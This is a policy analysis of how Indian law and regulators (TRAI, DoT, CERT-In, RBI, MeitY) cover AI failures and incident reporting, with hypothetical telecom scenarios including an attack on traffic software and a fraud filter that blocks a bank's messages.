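Suppose a man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he should see a doctor, and it tells him to rest. The medical device rules cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis, so they probably don't reach a chatbot offered for everyday questions. He could claim for poor service under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 if he pays for a subscription, but he may have no claim if he uses the free version, because the Act defines a consumer as someone who pays or promises to pay.

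Sector regulators have even less power over the developers of general-purpose models. TRAI can supervise a phone company's chatbot and RBI a bank's, but neither supervises the developer of the model behind both. If that model has a security flaw, the phone company, the bank and a hospital may each find it separately, and no regulator would be in a position to see that the three problems had one cause. In March 2024, MeitY tried to deal with developers directly by advising companies to get government permission before offering under-tested models to Indian users, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later.

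Anti-discrimination laws cover some hiring software. The Code on Wages, 2019, which took effect in November 2025, bars employers from discriminating by sex when they recruit, and disability law adds some protection. But no general statute stops a private employer from rejecting people because of their age. The October draft appears not to cover hiring software, so it would not help even people applying to a phone company.

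Data protection law will help with a different kind of hiring error. From May 2027, a company that is likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone must make sure the data is complete and accurate. An applicant could then complain that the software had the wrong degree on file, but not that it gave a correctly recorded degree too little weight.

People have the least protection from AI that the police use. The data protection law exempts work to prevent, investigate and prosecute crimes from most of its duties, though the police must still keep the data secure. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 lets police take photographs and iris scans of people they arrest but sets no accuracy standard for software that compares faces. India's states run their own police forces, and there is no national police regulator to write such a standard. Someone the software wrongly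 matches would have to argue in court that the police had violated the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised as fundamental in 2017.

### Cross-sector rules on content, data and consumers

MeitY's most direct binding rules on AI concern fake content. The ministry amended the Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amendments cover audio, images and video made or altered with software to look or sound real. Services that offer tools for making such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-generated and take steps to check the answer. Platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government, down from 36.

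The labelling rules don't cover plain text, so a chatbot's bad medical advice needs no label. They also do little about phone scams. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money will not label the call, and the phone company carrying it neither made nor hosted the recording. The main penalty for a platform that breaks the rules is losing its protection from liability for what users post, which matters only if somebody then sues or prosecutes it.

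The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 is broader and applies to almost any company that handles digital personal data, including foreign companies that offer services to people in India. MeitY published the detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the duties start in mid-May 2027. Companies will then need consent or another legal ground to use the data, and will have to protect it and report breaches. Those that the government designates as "significant" must also check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights. The maximum penalty for poor security is 2.5 billion rupees, which is 25,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation of a TRAI direction.

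The Act is much weaker on the decisions companies make with the data. It gives people no right to a human review or an explanation of an automated decision. It also doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer can probably train a model on somebody's public posts without breaking this law.

Consumer law applies to paid services in every industry, including telecoms. The Central Consumer Protection Authority can act for many customers at once, for example if an operator advertises a spam filter that "never blocks a genuine call" but it blocks thousands of genuine calls. But the law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it doesn't protect a rejected job applicant, who is not the employer's customer.

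These cross-sector laws are India's main binding rules on AI, or will be once the data duties start, because they cover the most companies and carry the largest penalties. SEBI's rule, the medical device licences and TRAI's 2023 spam direction are also binding, but each applies to a small group. The cross-sector laws deal mainly with the data that goes into a system and the content that comes out, and seldom require a company to show that the system works properly or treats people fairly. RBI's guidance and TRAI's October draft do address performance and fairness, but neither is binding. An operator whose traffic software gives villages poor service for years might therefore face no penalty, although from 2027 it could face a very large one for leaking its customers' addresses.

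### Overlapping duties to report incidents

Cybersecurity has the most duplication. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of MeitY, is the national cybersecurity agency. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies and government bodies to report 20 types of incident to it within six hours of noticing them. These include data breaches and attacks on wireless networks, critical infrastructure and AI systems. A company that does not comply risks a fine, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The law firm Trilegal's *2022 CERT-In directions on reporting cyber incidents* points out that the directions don't make clear what the newer categories, such as attacks on AI, include.

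Telecom companies must also report security incidents to the central government, in practice DoT, under the Telecom Cyber Security Rules, 2024. They have six hours from becoming aware of an incident to send a first report and 24 hours to supply details such as the number of users affected, the area and the duration. Separate rules set the same six-hour deadline for infrastructure the government has designated as critical, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

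DoT has since extended its security rules to other industries. Nagar (2025) reports in *DoT notifies Telecom Cybersecurity Amendment Rules to curb fraud* that an October 2025 amendment covers businesses that use telecom identifiers, such as a bank or shopping app that recognises customers by their phone numbers. The Internet and Mobile Association of India had called the proposal regulatory overreach. DoT later republished the amendment by accident, withdrew the duplicate and confirmed that the original was still in force (Press Information Bureau, *Department of Telecommunications’ Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025*, 2025). A bank may therefore have security duties to DoT as well as to RBI and CERT-In.

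On 4 November 2026, five days after TRAI published its draft, CERT-In issued guidelines for auditing AI security in every industry. Under the guidelines, companies should classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). TRAI's draft uses the same four words for the severity of incidents, so "critical" could refer to either a system's risk or an incident's severity at a telecom company.

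TRAI and CERT-In also want companies to classify the risk of AI systems by different factors. CERT-In's include how independently a system makes decisions, how sensitive its data is and whether the company can undo any damage. Software that manages network traffic might be high-risk for TRAI because the network relies on it, but only moderate-risk for CERT-In if it holds no personal data and engineers can quickly reverse its decisions. The operator would need to assess it twice and explain why the ratings differ.

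CERT-In's audits would cover nine areas, including bias, explainability and data quality, which overlap with the assessments in TRAI's draft. Companies would also have to keep audit logs for 180 days and be able to trace changes to training data, prompts and settings. This overlap would save TRAI some work, because it could use those logs when it investigates a failure.

The audit guidelines are probably advice, except for the six-hour deadline for reporting attacks on AI, which is binding because it comes from CERT-In's 2022 directions. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the guidelines name no legal provision, start date or consequence for ignoring them. CERT-In's *Advisories*, a list on the agency's website, shows them separately from its directions under section 70B. However, CERT-In does not exempt small firms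 from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems.

### One attack, hour by hour

By early November 2026, telecom operators and infrastructure providers had held three or four rounds of talks on preventing AI-led cyberattacks, according to Business Standard's *Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks* (2026). Suppose such an attack succeeds against the imaginary operator with ten million subscribers.

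At 6 pm on a Monday, an intruder logs into the operator's traffic software with a supplier's stolen password and feeds it false readings, so that the busiest parts of a city appear empty. The software moves capacity elsewhere and calls start to fail. Engineers notice within minutes but suspect a power fault. At 7 pm the security team finds the login and realises this is an attack, which starts the six-hour deadlines for reporting to CERT-In and DoT. A cautious lawyer might count from the first failed calls instead, because the operator had noticed the outage by then, though not its cause.

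Service returns at 11 pm, five hours after it failed. At about the same time, staff discover that the intruder also copied 300,000 names and addresses from a customer database. The operator must report the outage to TRAI too, because since 2023 TRAI has required operators to report within 24 hours any outage that lasts more than four hours across a district.

| Due | What the operator sends | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
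| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 am Tuesday | First report of the attack | CERT-In | Binding |
| 1 am Tuesday | First report of the attack | DoT | Binding |
| 5 am Tuesday | Report of the data breach, if the first report left it out | CERT-In | Binding |
| 6 pm Tuesday | Report of the outage | TRAI | Binding |
| 7 pm Tuesday | Number of users affected, area, duration and repairs | DoT | Binding |
| Without delay after 11 pm Monday | Notice of the data breach | Data Protection Board and each affected customer | Starts in May 2027 |
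| 11 pm Thursday | Detailed account of the data breach | Data Protection Board | Starts in May 2027 |
| No deadline yet | Report of a critical AI incident | TRAI | Draft |

Once all of these duties apply, the operator will have to report one attack to four public bodies. The first reports will be due while the few engineers who must prepare them are still trying to restore service and lock the intruder out. These reports can be short, and CERT-In accepts them by phone or email, so the burden is tolerable for a large company. At a small internet provider, one person might have to choose between fixing the network and reporting the attack.

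The 300,000 customers are worse off than the public bodies because, until May 2027, the operator probably has no general legal duty to tell them their data was stolen.

For this attack, the October draft would give the government little that it does not already receive. TRAI would learn more about the AI itself, such as why it relied on the false readings and why engineers took so long to override it, but the operator could easily add that to its DoT report on an extra page. TRAI does have a good reason to want its own copy, because a lesson about traffic software could easily get lost among all the incidents the government records. There were about 2.43 million in 2025, or more than 6,600 a day, compared with 1.15 million in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026).

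A shared form would remove most of the duplication. The operator would fill it in once, and each body would receive the parts it needs. According to Digital Watch, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre has already worked on reports that would include the AI application, the cause, the location and the severity. Getting TRAI, DoT and CERT-In to accept the same form could be an early success for the AI Governance Group in coordinating regulators.

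### The same outage without an attacker

Now suppose nobody attacked the operator, and the traffic software moved capacity out of the city after misreading a change in demand. DoT's security rules and the data protection rules would not apply, because there was no intruder and no stolen data. It is less clear whether CERT-In's rules would apply. Agarwal and Nene think its 2013 rules define a cyber incident broadly enough to include a complete outage, but the incidents that companies must report are mostly attacks. TRAI would hear about the outage only if it lasted more than four hours.

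Slower failures can fall outside every existing duty. Agarwal and Nene list twelve kinds of telecom AI failure that are neither security incidents nor data breaches. For example, software might reboot equipment at the busiest time of day, repair the wrong sites first after a storm or give worse service to people with certain brands of phone. They also describe a model that aims radio signals at phones. Its developers train it on data from users along one diagonal path across a square area, then test it on more data from the same path. It passes perfectly, but people in the rest of the square get a poor signal.

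The October draft would help most here, because it would require the operator to record and investigate such failures even though no attacker was involved. TRAI may have taken the idea from this paper. The paper's introduction lists bias, unintended model behaviour and attacks, and emphasises critical components. EconoTimes reported the same three risks from TRAI's draft, in the same order and with the same emphasis. The paper proposes that either TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre collect the reports. Agarwal was the DoT official on the committee behind the national guidelines.

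But the draft would only partly close the gap. Agarwal and Nene criticise the EU's AI Act because a company must report a disruption to critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", which leaves out gradual harm. TRAI's draft has a milder version of the same problem, because an operator would probably rate the poor signal outside the diagonal path as moderate and not report it. Agarwal and Nene also limit compulsory reports to high-risk incidents, but they would let customers and suppliers report problems voluntarily. TRAI could add voluntary reporting and ask each operator for a yearly count of its moderate and low-severity incidents by type and area, so that it could see when many small complaints came from the same villages.

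### When a fraud filter blocks a bank's messages

Some failures involve two regulators, neither of which can resolve the whole problem. Suppose a telecom operator's fraud filter misclassifies a bank's text messages as phishing and blocks them. Forty thousand customers don't receive the passcodes they need to make payments, and a few also miss a warning that somebody is emptying their account.

Agarwal and Nene say Airtel's anti-spam system could accidentally block legitimate messages. They treat this as a problem of fairness and service quality rather than a security breach, so the operator would have no clear duty to report it to CERT-In or DoT. Under the October draft, TRAI would hear about it only if the operator rated the incident high or critical.

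The operator decides whether to unblock the messages, because it runs the filter. The bank can point out that it registered its sender name and message templates, as TRAI's spam regulations require. If the operator still refuses, TRAI can direct it to follow those regulations but does not rule on individual complaints or award compensation. The telecom tribunal hears disputes between telecom companies, and between a telecom company and a group of consumers. A single bank doesn't fit easily into either category, so it would probably have to sue for its losses under a contract, which may be with a bulk-messaging firm rather than the operator.

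RBI has no authority over the filter. It can only make the bank less dependent on text messages, which it has started to do with rules that took effect in April 2026. These rules let banks confirm payments by other means, such as an app.

A customer whose passcode never arrived will most likely complain to the bank, which can truthfully answer that it sent the message. If the bank has not resolved the complaint after 30 days, she can go to RBI's ombudsman, who can rule against the bank but not the phone company. She can also complain to the phone company and then appeal, but the same company handles the appeal. Few people would take a failed payment to a consumer commission, though one could hear a case against both the bank and the phone company. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that these commissions can deal with telecom services.

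The customer who lost money is in a better position. Under RBI's 2017 rules, a customer bears none of the loss from a fraud that was neither her fault nor the bank's if she reports it within three working days of receiving the bank's alert. If the filter blocked the alert, she can argue that the three days never began. The bank would then have to refund her, even though it had sent the alert on time, and try to recover the money from the operator.

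As with missed fraud, the operator's own records might contain none of these complaints. TRAI could help by requiring operators to warn a registered sender as soon as they block its messages, and RBI could help by requiring banks to pass complaints about missing messages to the operator.
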